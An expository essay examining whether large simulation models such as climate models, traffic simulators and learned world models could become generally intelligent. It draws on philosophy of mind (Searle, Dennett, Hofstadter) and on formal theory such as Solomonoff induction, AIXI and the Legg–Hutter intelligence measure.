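# Large simulation models as a possible route to general intelligence

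## The claim that a large enough simulation could become intelligent

A simulation model is a computer program that calculates how some part of the world changes over time. Climate models do this for the atmosphere, oceans and ice, and traffic models do it for the vehicles on a road network. Over the decades, their builders have divided the world into finer pieces and fed in more measurements, and the models have come to match reality more closely. Some people have argued that enough growth of this kind could produce general intelligence, which is the ability to learn and carry out most kinds of cognitive task, including unfamiliar ones, at about human level or above.

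The argument has no standard version. Different parts of it appear in essays, company announcements and research papers, and they rest on different premises, so evidence against one version may not affect another. Climate models and traffic control systems are the clearest test cases because they are large, run on real data and are used daily.

The definition of general intelligence above leaves out consciousness and does not mention goals. Some researchers instead define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Under that definition, a program that only predicts could never be intelligent, however good its predictions became, so the definition would settle the question without any test.

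### Simulators, controllers and agents

A simulator computes how the state of a system changes from one moment to the next:

next state = *f*(state, input)

The state is a full description of the system at one moment, the input is whatever reaches the system from outside, and *f* is the rule that produces the next state from them. In a climate model, the state includes the temperature, wind and humidity in every cell of a grid over the Earth. The input includes sunlight and the amount of greenhouse gas in the air. The program applies *f* repeatedly, using each result as the starting state for the next step.

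In a physics-based model, people write *f* as equations, such as those of fluid flow. In a learned simulator, machine learning fits *f* to records of how the system has behaved. Physics-based models also contain approximations. Most clouds, for instance, are too small for a climate model's grid, so modellers represent them with an approximate formula called a parameterisation.

Suppose 12 cars wait at a junction on the north–south road and 5 on the east–west road. During the next phase of the lights, 2 more cars will join the first queue and 1 will join the second, and a green light lets up to 8 cars through. A simulator with these rules computes that a green light for north–south leaves 6 cars waiting on each road, while a green light for east–west leaves 14 on the north–south road and none on the east–west road. It can compute the result of either choice, but it lacks a way to choose between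 them, because nothing in *f* favours either.

A controller adds a rule for choosing the input:

input = rule(sensor readings)

"Give green to the longer queue" is such a rule, and here it picks north–south. A more elaborate controller might run the simulator for both options and choose the one that leaves fewer cars waiting, 12 instead of 14. It is still a controller, because engineers set its objective in advance.

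An agent chooses the input for its expected effect on a goal, and the goal can change:

input = the action with the best expected result, given the current goal

If an ambulance joins the east–west queue, an agent told to get the ambulance through switches the lights, even though this leaves more cars waiting. If told to cut exhaust fumes beside a school, the agent works out another pattern without anyone rewriting its rule. All three programs can use the same *f*.

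Many authors use "agent" more loosely. *Between the motion and the act* (von Csefalvay, 2025) quotes Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition that an agent is anything that perceives through sensors and acts through actuators. A traffic light with a detector in the road would qualify. The paper also points out that people who build agent-based simulations have long used the word differently, for the simulated people or vehicles inside their models. The narrower sense is the useful one here because a general intelligence would have to get beyond a fixed objective.

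### World models, and three ways of describing a system

A world model is a system's internal means of predicting its environment, including the effects of its own actions. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality. The term has since spread so widely that its meaning has become unclear. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes world models as internal simulators that learn the structure and dynamics of an environment, and reports no consensus on what they should predict or how to build them. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the meaning "surprisingly ambiguous".

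World Labs, a company that builds models of three-dimensional scenes, sorts world models by their output. A renderer produces what a viewer would see, a simulator produces the underlying state, and a planner produces actions. A rendered city may look flawless from the air but break down when someone tries to drive through it. A survey of the field, *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), separates models that output an action or a score from those that return a state, as a traditional simulator does. A company that says it has built a world model may therefore mean any of several things, and a finding about planners may not apply to renderers.

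By these definitions, a climate model is a simulator and only part of a world model. It can predict what happens if emissions double, but its users supply the emissions figures. The program takes no actions of its own, so it has no such effects to predict.

In 2025, writers on AI safety who were debating how to think about language models (programs trained to predict text) drew a related distinction between agents, tools and simulators. They asked which description captures a system's behaviour most briefly: the outcome it aims at (an agent), the use it offers to someone else (a tool), or the rules that turn the present state into the next one (a simulator). Their plainest example of a simulator was a weather model, which applies the rules of the atmosphere but is not itself weather.

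A simulator will show agent-like behaviour if the system it simulates contains agents. Language models train on text written by people, who have goals, so a model that continues such text well will produce characters who plan and persuade. A model of the same design trained on weather records would produce weather, which has no goals. One participant in the debate proposed this as a test and doubted that anyone seriously expected such a model to behave as an agent.

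Even when a simulation contains agents, imitating an agent is different from being one. A program trained to imitate chess grandmasters will reproduce their likely mistakes, whereas one trained to win by reinforcement learning (trial and error in which rewarded actions become more likely) will try to win from every position. Traffic simulations are an intermediate case on this account, because they contain drivers but usually reduce them to a few fixed rules about speed and distance.

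### The complexity version

The oldest version of the argument relies on size and intricacy alone:

1. Intelligence appears by itself once a system is complex enough.
2. Simulations become more complex as they grow.
3. Therefore a large enough simulation will become intelligent.

In *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden* (1988), the computer designer Daniel Hillis gave the clearest statement of the first premise in order to criticise it. Simple rules of interaction between water molecules produce snowflakes and whirlpools, which are hard to predict from the rules. If intelligence arose from neurons in the same way, a network of artificial neurons would "spontaneously begin to think" once it reached some critical mass. Hillis found the idea seductive because it would let engineers build intelligence without first understanding it, but he objected that emergence by itself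 gives no guidance on how to build such a system and no insight into why it would work.

In the same essay, Hillis estimated from experiments on human memory that an intelligent machine would need about a billion bits of storage, give or take a factor of a hundred. The top of that range is about 12 gigabytes. An ordinary laptop now holds far more, and large climate models run on much bigger machines. If his estimate is anywhere near right, storage stopped being the obstacle long ago, and what matters is how a system organises what it stores.

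A simpler objection is that the atmosphere is more complex than any model of it, yet it does not think. A defender can reply that intelligence needs the right sort of complexity, but then the first premise does not support the argument until someone specifies that sort.

Popular writing has nevertheless kept the idea alive. Annalee Newitz's Gizmodo article *The Unexpected Places Where Artificial Intelligence Will Emerge* lists everyday systems that might become intelligent: search engines, recommendation engines, spam filters, state surveillance, trading systems, military robots and space probes. It does not include climate models or traffic controllers. Much of its support comes from novels and television, and its reasons have little to do with size. It includes spam filters and recommendation engines because they have to anticipate what people want, and robots because they have bodies.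 *Is AI Dangerous?*, a post on Scientific American's former blog network, comes closer to those two examples by including traffic monitors among the internet-connected devices whose interaction might produce a strong AI. The post compares the general idea to throwing spare parts into a box and hoping for a bicycle, but argues that the internet differs because it is full of algorithms that look for structure. On whether intelligence could result, the author writes, "I don't know, and neither does anyone else."

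A later, more careful version of the claim relies on cooperation instead of complexity. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that a "patchwork" route to artificial general intelligence (AGI) deserves serious consideration. On this route, general ability first appears in groups of less capable agents with complementary skills. Because the components are already agents, the hypothesis lends little support to the idea that a simulator could become an agent by growing.

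### The prediction version

A second line of argument starts from what accurate prediction demands:

1. To predict a system well in all circumstances, a model must capture the processes that drive it.
2. A model that grows, and trains on ever more of the world, will come to predict nearly everything well.
3. Such a model will have captured the processes behind nearly everything, human thought included.
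4. Whatever has captured all that understands the world well enough to count as generally intelligent.

Runway's *Universal World Simulator* (2025) asserts the first two steps almost word for word. The company, which makes video-generation software, states that video models trained at large enough scale become world models, because "to predict the next frame, a video model must learn how the world works." It says language models will not solve hard problems such as climate, because text only distils what people already know. It expects interactive simulations indistinguishable from the real world in about five years, and within ten years it expects simulations of physics and biology good enough to solve a significant share of today's scientific problems. These forecasts are about science, and Runway does not take the fourth step of calling the resulting simulator a general intelligence.

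In *Towards Universal Simulation*, Anastasis Germanidis (2024), one of Runway's founders, recalls DeepMind's pitch to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, and proposes starting with the "everything else". A single model would train on text, video, scientific measurements and raw sensor data, from particle interactions to the lives of stars, and aim to predict a growing share of all observations. Researchers would then run experiments inside the model. Germanidis argues that the bottleneck in science is running experiments, not coming up with ideas for them. Because he proposes this as an alternative to building a general intelligence, it would be a mistake to cite it as a prediction that one will appear.

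The closest thing to evidence for the second premise is TimesFM, a forecasting model trained on a mixture that includes traffic, weather, web-page views and hospital data. Germanidis cites it in support of the suggestion that training on unrelated subjects lets a model find common "programs" useful for all of them. Without further training, TimesFM forecast unseen series as well as specialist models trained on those series alone. This is real transfer, but it is between forecasting tasks and does not involve planning, explanation or language.

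Critics dispute the first premise. In *A Government of Agents*, the historian of science Orit Halpern (2026) argues that AI weather models extend statistical patterns from past data into the future without explaining them. If Halpern is right, a model can forecast storms very well without containing any explanation of why they form. The dispute is partly empirical, because a model that has only memorised patterns should fail when those patterns change.

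The prediction version is also the closest to the scaling hypothesis, the view that models keep gaining abilities as their size, data and computing power increase.

### The component version

Other authors give the simulator a smaller role, as the costliest part of something larger:

1. A generally intelligent system needs a world model and a means of choosing actions with it.
2. The world model is much the harder of the two to build.
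3. A large and accurate simulator can serve as that world model.
4. Therefore, once the simulator exists, a modest addition will produce general intelligence.

World Labs comes close to this claim when it calls simulation the "linchpin" and the most consequential of the three functions it identifies. It argues that all three depend on the same knowledge of geometry and physics, so a model that can draw a cup from any angle should in principle be able to compute what happens when someone pushes the cup, and to plan a hand movement that picks it up. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper on language models that predict how a software environment will respond to an action, calls world modelling "a crucial missing piece in the path to general agents". It cites a proof that any agent able to generalise across a broad enough range of tasks must have learned a world model.

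The proof, as cited, shows that a world model is necessary. The component version depends on the much stronger claim that a world model is nearly sufficient, and World Labs itself gives a reason to doubt this. The essay describes planners as the least mature of the three kinds, with almost all robot demonstrations confined to constrained laboratory setups, few objects and short tasks. If choosing actions were the easy part, planners would probably be further along. A defender could answer that planners are weak because today's simulators are weak. This answer has some support, since *From Generation to Simulation* judges current world models "markedly short of a rigorous simulator", with gaps in how precisely users can control them, how much information they provide about the state and whether anyone can verify their output.

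The third premise fits the test cases poorly. A climate model covers the whole planet but does not represent doors, sentences or people, so a planner attached to it could at most choose among climate policies.

### The inhabitant version

The last version moves the intelligence out of the simulator and into something that lives there:

1. Intelligence arises in agents that face a varied environment, through evolution or through learning by trial and error.
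2. A simulation can supply such an environment faster and more cheaply than the world can.
3. Therefore intelligent agents will arise inside a rich enough simulation.

An early form of the claim appears in the introduction to Hillis's *Close to the Singularity*, which describes computers fast enough to simulate evolution. Programs on these computers began as random instructions and produced successors by competing with one another. The introduction suggests that this method could well produce the first machine capable of real thought.

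In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) of Google DeepMind present a learned model that generates a navigable scene from a text description, frame by frame, as a user moves through it. They call world models "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI" because agents can train in an unlimited supply of simulated environments. In *Project Genie*, Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026) also link the work to the goal of building AGI, which they say requires systems that can cope with the diversity of the real world.

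Parker-Holder and Fruchter describe a set-up in which the agent and the simulator are separate. They gave goals to SIMA, an agent built for three-dimensional virtual settings, and SIMA sent movement commands to Genie 3. Genie 3 had no information about the goals and computed only what would follow from each command. Any resulting intelligence would belong to SIMA, which people put there. As a research programme, this is the best supported of the four versions, but it is also the least relevant to whether a simulator could become intelligent.

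Parker-Holder and Fruchter list interactions among several independent agents as an unsolved problem, and report sessions of a few minutes. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* objects more generally that accurate simulation takes a great deal of real-world data, so builders of a simulator still have to do the slow work of collecting it. Older large models were unsuitable because the simulated agents in World3, the program behind the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth*, could not learn or evolve, as Halpern notes, and a standard climate model has no agents at all.

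### Authors who name climate models or traffic systems

A few authors mention the test cases explicitly, but none goes as far as making the claim. In *The gathering swarm*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Mohammed Gharbawi (2025) argues that AGI may emerge from a group of narrow agents, and gives coordinated traffic signals as a working example. He then concedes that his examples "clearly do not have the agency and intentionality necessary for general intelligence".

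The boldest language about climate models comes from the philosopher Benjamin Bratton, who in *A New Philosophy Of Planetary Computation* calls the simulations that revealed climate change "a self-disclosure of Earth's intelligence and agency". Philip Maughan's *Planetary Intelligence* (2023), written for the research programme that Bratton directs, treats global climate models as part of a collective intelligence operating at planetary scale. This intelligence belongs to the Earth and its civilisation together, so a model can be part of it without having any general intelligence of its own.

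Ambitious simulation projects have had other aims. EarthSky's *Simulate everything* describes the Living Earth Simulator, a plan to simulate everything from global weather and financial transactions to local traffic in order to understand them scientifically. Halpern, who criticises the hope that such platforms will make decisions by themselves, writes that later phases of Destination Earth, the European Union's digital twin of the Earth, may also optimise urban traffic. Optimising traffic would make part of the twin a controller, with an objective that officials choose.

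### What would count as evidence

Some impressive results would not settle whether a large enough simulation could become intelligent. Realistic output would not, because a renderer can produce it without any usable state underneath. Storms that form unprompted inside a climate model would not either, because they show that the equations work, and the complexity is in the simulated air.

A model that has stored only past regularities can pass an ordinary test but fail two more informative kinds. An out-of-distribution test uses cases unlike those the model trained on, such as a storm stronger than any in its records. An intervention test changes one part of a system from outside, such as by closing a road, and checks whether the model predicts the consequences.

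| Version | Would support it | Would count against it | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Growth brings abilities that nobody built in and that have nothing to do with the simulated subject | Decades of growth bring better forecasts and no new kind of task | Philosophical work on simulation; the record of climate models and traffic controllers |
| Prediction | The model handles unfamiliar cases and interventions, and its skill carries over to other tasks | Accuracy holds only near the training data | Theorems on prediction; experiments on weather and scene models; language models |
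| Component | A simple planner does well on many new tasks once the simulator improves | Better simulators help little until people also redesign the planner | Theorems on agents and world models; systems that plan with a simulator |
| Inhabitant | Agents trained in simulation cope with varied tasks outside it | Agents exploit the simulator's errors and fail outside it | Agents trained inside simulators |

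"Large enough" has no defined size, so a defender of the claim can always respond to a failure by asking for a bigger model. A better test is whether performance on unrelated tasks improves as models grow. If forecasts improve tenfold while that performance stays at zero, there is no trend to suggest that a bigger model would do better.

If a large simulation did become intelligent, researchers would still have to work out whether its size was the cause. Suppose engineers enlarge a traffic simulator, also train it on text, attach a planner and reward it for following instructions, and the resulting system can both manage a city's roads and draft its budget. Enlarging the simulator might have contributed little to that result. To find out, researchers would have to keep the text, planner and rewards fixed, vary only the size and accuracy of the traffic simulation, and check whether the budgets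 improved.

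## Whether simulating a thing gives the simulator its properties

A simulated storm has a wind speed, a rainfall total and a path, but its rain doesn't make anything wet. Philosophers disagree about whether a good enough simulation of thinking would be thinking, or would differ from it as simulated rain differs from real rain. The complexity version of the argument depends on the answer, because it requires that a large simulation can acquire an ability nobody built into it.

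### Rainstorms, cows and mathematicians

The best-known argument that simulated thought isn't real thought comes from the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains and Programs* (1980). Searle imagined sitting in a closed room with a rulebook, written in English, for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the symbols, copies out the matching ones and passes them back, and the rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese, although he has done everything a computer running the same rules would do. Searle concluded that no program produces understanding merely by running, because a program by itself can only generate its own next state.

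Searle argued that people readily accept, for other subjects, that a simulation lacks the properties of the thing it simulates. Nobody expects a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood, a simulated rainstorm to drench anyone, or a simulation of lactation to produce milk. He thought that expecting understanding from a simulation of understanding was the same mistake. He accepted that machines can think, since he counted the brain as a thinking machine, but he claimed that a machine needs the brain's causal powers to think and that software alone cannot provide them.

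In a letter that the philosopher Daniel Dennett quoted in an exchange in The New York Review of Books, Searle insisted that a man with bits of paper is no different from a man alone, however big the program. Dennett replied that a person together with the Library of Congress and its staff might well have powers that the person alone lacks.

Dennett gave a more direct answer in his reflections on *The Turing Test* (1981), in an anthology he edited with the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Milking a simulated cow yields only a representation of milk, which nobody can drink. But a good simulation of a mathematician produces representations of proofs, and a representation of a valid proof is a proof. Dennett then asked whether the mind is more like milk or a song. Its product looks abstract, like a proof, if it is control of the body, but concrete, like milk, if it is a special substance,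 such as a quantity of pain or love.

Hofstadter (1981), in *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test*, made the same point about arithmetic. One character in the dialogue doubts that a cash register calculates when its gears mesh. Another answers that, by the same reasoning, people do not calculate either, because their neurons only fire according to the laws of physics.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, David Chalmers later proposed that a simulation of X is an X if being an X depends only on how the parts of a system are organised. Calculating meets this condition, but being wet does not. Some philosophers reject even the arithmetic example. Fred Dretske held that adding machines do not literally add, and that people add by using them. Hauser, in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, noted instead that his calculator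 seems to calculate and that calculating seems to be a kind of thinking, yet most people would deny that the calculator thinks.

Philosophers still disagree about whether Searle's argument is sound. Searle grants that the room answers as well as a Chinese speaker, and denies only that anything in it understands Chinese. Because general intelligence is a matter of ability, a program could have it even if Searle is right about understanding.

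### What a climate model could share with the climate

The outcome of this dispute makes little difference for a climate model. If Searle is right, simulating a thing gives the program none of the powers that matter. If Hofstadter and Dennett are right, a simulation can share the abstract properties of its subject, such as the spiral form of a hurricane or the order in which a drought develops. But air and water do not think, so a climate model would not gain the ability to think by simulating them, even if simulated thinking is real thinking.

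Traffic is a slightly harder case, because drivers think. But simulated drivers share with real ones only the few fixed rules that the traffic model keeps. They brake when the car ahead slows, but they could not explain a detour to a passenger.

A computer running a climate model does an enormous amount of arithmetic, which the atmosphere does not obviously do. By Hofstadter's reasoning, this arithmetic is real calculation. If calculating is enough for thinking, then climate models already think, but so does Hauser's pocket calculator, and neither can take on a new kind of task.

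### Weather as computation

The physicist Stephen Wolfram has proposed that, beyond some low threshold, a system's behaviour generally amounts to computation as sophisticated as computation can ever be. He calls this the principle of computational equivalence, and in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* he applies it to both abstract systems and the natural world. Turbulent air is complicated enough to pass a low threshold, so if the principle holds, a thunderstorm performs computation as sophisticated as a brain's, and so would a detailed simulation of the storm. The principle is a conjecture, although mathematicians have proved that some very simple systems can carry out any computation that a computer can.

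If the principle is true, it counts against the idea that making a simulation larger makes it intelligent. The threshold would be so low that a modest simulation of water in a tank may already have reached the maximum sophistication, in which case a simulation of the whole planet would be no more sophisticated.

Sophisticated computation also does not by itself provide usable answers. To use a thunderstorm to find the prime factors of a large number, someone would have to arrange the air so that its starting state encoded the number, and know which later pattern of gusts encoded the factors. The principle suggests that such a code might exist, but it gives no method for finding one. If someone works out the factors first and then chooses gusts to stand for them, the storm has not helped to find the factors.

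Hofstadter and Dennett, in their commentary on Searle, made a similar objection to finding minds everywhere. They argued that the holes in a Swiss cheese could spell out the history of the United States if the code were invented afterwards. They proposed that a mind must have a sophisticated system of representations that updates itself and can be read with a code that stays the same over time. They were confident that nobody would find such a system in a car engine or a liver. A weather model comes closer, though it represents only the weather. Its code is fixed and public, because each number stands for a temperature, pressure or wind speed at a known place, and forecasting centres regularly correct those numbers with new observations.

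Like any simulator, a climate model has no goals, and a physics-based one does not learn either. After a thousand simulated years it still applies the same *f*, and it improves only when people revise the code.

Wolfram distinguishes brains from computation in general. He argues that much of the world is computationally irreducible, meaning that the only general way to learn what a system will do is to run its rules step by step. Any such system also contains "pockets of reducibility", regularities that allow shortcuts. Brains survive by using these shortcuts. A human brain takes in signals from a few million sensors, passes them through about 100 billion neurons and decides a few times a second what to do with a few hundred "actuators", the parts of the body it can move. A climate model, by contrast, turns one huge description of the atmosphere into another of the same size without making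 a decision.

Wolfram lists what he thinks matters in both brains and artificial neural networks: many inputs and few outputs, irreducible computation inside, training on the world as it is, and size. A large physics-based climate model has the size and probably the irreducible computation, but it doesn't reduce many inputs to a few outputs, and nobody trains it as a whole on the world. People found the shortcuts in its parameterisations and wrote them in, whereas a learned simulator has to find its own. Wolfram's distinction is therefore more compatible with the prediction version than with the complexity version.

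### Whether a model has to be perfect

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith attack the simulation route from another side. In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, they argue that no simulation could ever be good enough. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain's cognitive system in software.
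3. Mathematics cannot model a complex system well enough to predict its behaviour.
4. Therefore nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

They support the third premise with two features of complex systems. Such systems are non-ergodic, meaning that averaging over space and time loses information about them. They are also non-Markovian, meaning that their behaviour depends on more than the last one or two steps. A modeller can often handle the second feature by storing the relevant history as part of the present state. A climate model does this with soil moisture, through which last month's rain affects this month's heat.

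Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, objects that the argument shows at most a practical limit on the mathematics now in use. To prove that artificial general intelligence is impossible, Landgrebe and Smith would have to rule out every kind of model anyone might yet invent. He adds that the specialists whose book on complex systems they cite deny that such systems are beyond understanding.

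Rapaport's main reply is that intelligence does not require a perfect model. People differ in ability, so a machine would only have to come within the human range. Landgrebe and Smith say that self-driving cars need the reliability of mathematical proof, but human drivers manage without it, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than people do would be good enough. Rapaport also distinguishes simulation from emulation. One system simulates another if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs by any method, and emulates it if it also follows the same internal procedure. Most AI researchers aim only for simulation.

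Rapaport makes the stronger case. Weather forecasting shows that an imperfect model of a complex system can be very useful. Landgrebe and Smith also call mastery of language necessary and sufficient for artificial general intelligence, and hold that nobody could collect adequate training material for it. Yet language models trained on collected text now converse fluently, and building them did not require emulating a brain.

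However, the reply does little to support the idea that making climate models ever more accurate will make them intelligent. If people act intelligently with rough and often mistaken models of the world, then a climate model probably lacks intelligence for some reason other than its remaining inaccuracy.

### A simulation that contains brains

The objection that air and water do not think would not apply to a simulation of the Earth so detailed that it included people. In Hofstadter's dialogue, one character says that a simulated hurricane is not wet, and another answers that an incredibly detailed program could include simulated people on the ground, who would experience the rain as real people do.

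A finer grid alone would not make a weather or climate model simulate people. A neuron's cell body is roughly a hundredth of a millimetre across, a billionth the width of a ten-kilometre grid cell, and each refinement of the grid multiplies the computation needed to run the model. Even at that scale, the equations of fluid flow would describe only air and water. The builders would also have to add the chemistry of living cells, and then either start the simulation with people in it or wait for simulated creatures to evolve.

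*Are We Sims?* (Beisbart 2014) offers a way to work out what in a successful brain simulation would resemble a brain. Beisbart distinguishes four ways a simulation represents its subject. It is a mathematical model because it solves equations about the subject. It is a fictional model because those equations describe an imagined system similar to the real one, such as artificial particles standing in for a galaxy. It is a pictorial model because of its images. The running computer is also a material model, as a scale model of a car is, although it resembles its subject far less.

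To show how weak it is, Beisbart traces the link between machine and subject. Let *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on be successive states of the computer. A first mapping, φ, takes each of them to the state of the imagined system that the computer prints out. A second, ψ, takes each imagined state to the class of real states that fit its description. If the simulation is accurate, the order of events carries over:

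if *c*₂ follows *c*₁, then ψ(φ(*c*₂)) follows ψ(φ(*c*₁))

Matching whole states of the computer to whole states of the subject is enough for prediction, but the computer's parts do not affect one another as the subject's parts do. In a system of many particles, each particle's movement depends on the forces from all the others. A computer simulating that system calculates the number for a particle's position from a few other stored numbers, following program instructions that correspond to nothing in the real system. The computer may also store the same quantity in different places at different times. A general-purpose computer simulating a brain is the same kind of hardware as one simulating a galaxy.

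Beisbart uses this to argue that hardware would not become conscious merely by simulating a brain, though he excludes special machines whose parts connect as neurons do. He does not claim that simulated people would be intelligent. But on his analysis, neurons affect one another as they do in a brain only in the imagined system. If organisation is what matters, as Hofstadter and Dennett hold, any intelligence belongs to the simulated people.

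Hofstadter and Dennett drew a similar distinction in their commentary on Searle's room. They pictured the simulated Chinese speaker as a woman and the person following the rules as a "demon". The woman can speak Chinese even if the demon doesn't, because they exist at different levels. They also described a variation by the philosopher John Haugeland, in which a tiny, fast demon passes signals between the neurons of a woman whose own brain chemistry has failed. Searle accepted that this woman still understands, and did not attribute her understanding to the demon. In a simulated Earth, the program that applies *f* everywhere has the demon's role, and it treats neurons and raindrops the same way.

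Their own reply to Searle credits understanding to the system as a whole, but this does not extend to a whole simulated Earth, because the system they have in mind is the one whose organisation produces the answers. In the Chinese room, this is nearly everything in the room, whereas in a simulated Earth it is a few brains among oceans, rocks and clouds. The real Earth is not a mathematician just because it contains people who can prove theorems. A user who wanted a proof from the simulation would have to get a message to one of its mathematicians. If the builders deleted the people, the simulation would still produce weather but could no longer produce proofs.

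### Intelligence as prediction

All of this assumes that predicting the weather is not itself a form of intelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, thinks that intelligence is prediction, whatever material carries it out, and that language models are really intelligent, according to Poggio Lab's *Interview Blaise Agüera y Arcas*. His definition challenges the assumption. In *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), he writes that most researchers still belong to a "denial" camp, which holds that AI models only simulate intelligence. He says that brains are literally computers, and the Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025) reports his claim that most of what they compute is predictions. In his essay for Nature, *What is the future of intelligence?*, he recalls that early critics thought predicting the next word could never lead to humour or logical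 reasoning, but larger models later began to make jokes and arguments.

The claim that a working simulation of intelligence is intelligence does not apply to a climate model, which simulates something else. But if intelligence is prediction, a climate model already has some, and so did the first self-replicating molecules, which Agüera y Arcas places on the same continuum. Under a definition this broad, a simulator can easily count as intelligent without being general. A climate model, for example, could predict rainfall perfectly and still be unable to predict the next word of a sentence.

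## What theory says about prediction, models and action

A climate model predicts just the climate, so perhaps it lacks general intelligence only because its subject is too narrow. Mathematicians have defined a predictor without this limit, which offers a way to test that idea. No computer could run this predictor, but theorists have worked out many of its properties, including what else it would need in order to act.

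### The ideal predictor

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff worked out how a machine with unlimited computing power should predict the next symbol of a sequence, whether the symbols encode weather readings, text or video. His method, Solomonoff induction, starts by giving every possible sequence *x* a weight:

ξ(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*)), summed over every program *p* whose output begins with *x*

The programs run on a fixed universal computer, which can run any program, and ℓ(*p*) is the length of *p* in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. The probability that the symbol *s* comes next is ξ(*xs*) / ξ(*x*), where *x* is the sequence so far and *xs* is that sequence with *s* added. In effect, the method runs every possible program, discards those whose output doesn't match the data so far, and takes a weighted average of the predictions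 of the rest.

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the example of predicting the next number in the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The rule 2*k* fits the sequence and gives 10. The polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits it equally well and gives 58. Nearly everyone answers 10, and Solomonoff's method also favours 10 because the program for 2*k* is shorter.

Suppose this method is predicting a string of 0s and 1s from a source whose probabilities a program could compute, and the shortest such program is *K* bits long. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) states that the expected squared errors of all the method's predictions then add up to no more than about 0.35 × *K*, apart from a constant. Because this total is finite even over endless predictions, the errors must shrink towards zero. Hutter concludes that the problem of predicting sequences has a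 universal solution if computing requirements are ignored. No program can carry out the full calculation, so *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls the method a formal but incomputable solution to all "passive" prediction problems, those in which the predictor's output has no effect on the data.

The sum runs over every program, so it includes every climate model and traffic simulator that anyone could write. This takes the prediction version of the argument to its limit, but the guarantee still covers only predictions. If two programs always produce the same data, no amount of data can distinguish them, and the method keeps averaging both, so it may never identify the process that produced the data.

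### Adding a rule for acting

Solomonoff's predictor outputs probabilities but does not choose actions. Hutter combined it with sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choosing a series of actions to maximize expected total reward. *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments* explains that decision theory suits active agents in known environments, while Solomonoff's method suits passive prediction in unknown ones. The combination, AIXI, is an active agent for unknown environments.

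AIXI works in cycles. In cycle *k* it takes an action *a*ₖ and receives an observation *o*ₖ and a reward *r*ₖ, which is a number. It chooses the action by this formula:

*a*ₖ = arg max[*a*ₖ] Σ[*o*ₖ*r*ₖ] … max[*a*ₘ] Σ[*o*ₘ*r*ₘ] (*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ) × ξ(*o*₁*r*₁ … *o*ₘ*r*ₘ | *a*₁ … *a*ₘ)

The square brackets show what each maximum or sum ranges over, *m* is the last cycle of the agent's life, and "arg max" means the action that gives the highest value. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last term is Solomonoff's weight with one change, which is that each program now receives the agent's actions as input:

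ξ(*o*₁*r*₁ … *o*ₘ*r*ₘ | *a*₁ … *a*ₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), summed over every program *q* that responds to those actions with those observations and rewards

AIXI multiplies the weight of each possible future by the total reward it would bring. It then sums over observations and rewards, which the environment determines, and maximizes over actions, which AIXI chooses. Like the simulator *f* in the earlier traffic-light example, ξ only predicts the results of actions. AIXI is an agent because it also uses rewards and maximization to choose an action.

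Hutter holds that active systems "cannot be reduced to induction systems", even though the extra part needed for acting is short to write down. He gives two examples of the difference.

In one example, an agent's first move is a choice between two actions. One sends it permanently to heaven, where every reward is 1, and the other to hell, where every reward is 0. Which action leads to heaven depends on which of two possible worlds the agent is in. An agent that doesn't know this can't find out before choosing, so no single agent does well in both worlds. A predictor never has this problem, because a wrong prediction does not change what happens next.

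In the other example, which resembles a combination lock, exactly one action earns a reward. Describing that action takes 20 bits, so there are about a million candidates, and any agent may have to try nearly all of them. But if a 20-bit program generates a fixed sequence, Hutter's bound implies that Solomonoff's predictor makes at most about 28 mistakes. The predictor makes far fewer mistakes because it receives the right answer after each one, while the agent learns only that its last attempt failed.

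Hutter argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. He and Jan Leike later weakened that claim by showing that any policy can be optimal in one of the main senses that AIXI is, given a suitable choice of universal computer. AIXI's formula is still useful as an exact statement of what an agent has in addition to a predictor.

### A score for policies

Legg and Hutter used the same ingredients to give a formula for intelligence, in the sense of achieving goals in many environments:

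Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in *E*

- Υ (upsilon) is the intelligence score.
- π is the agent's policy, a rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a program could compute and whose rewards never total more than 1.
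- *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ, so simple environments count for more.
- *V*(μ, π) is the total reward that the policy can expect in that environment.

Legg and Hutter work out how some programs would score on their measure of intelligence. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low because it earns rewards in one complicated environment and almost nowhere else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards would score higher because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. AIXI has the highest possible score.

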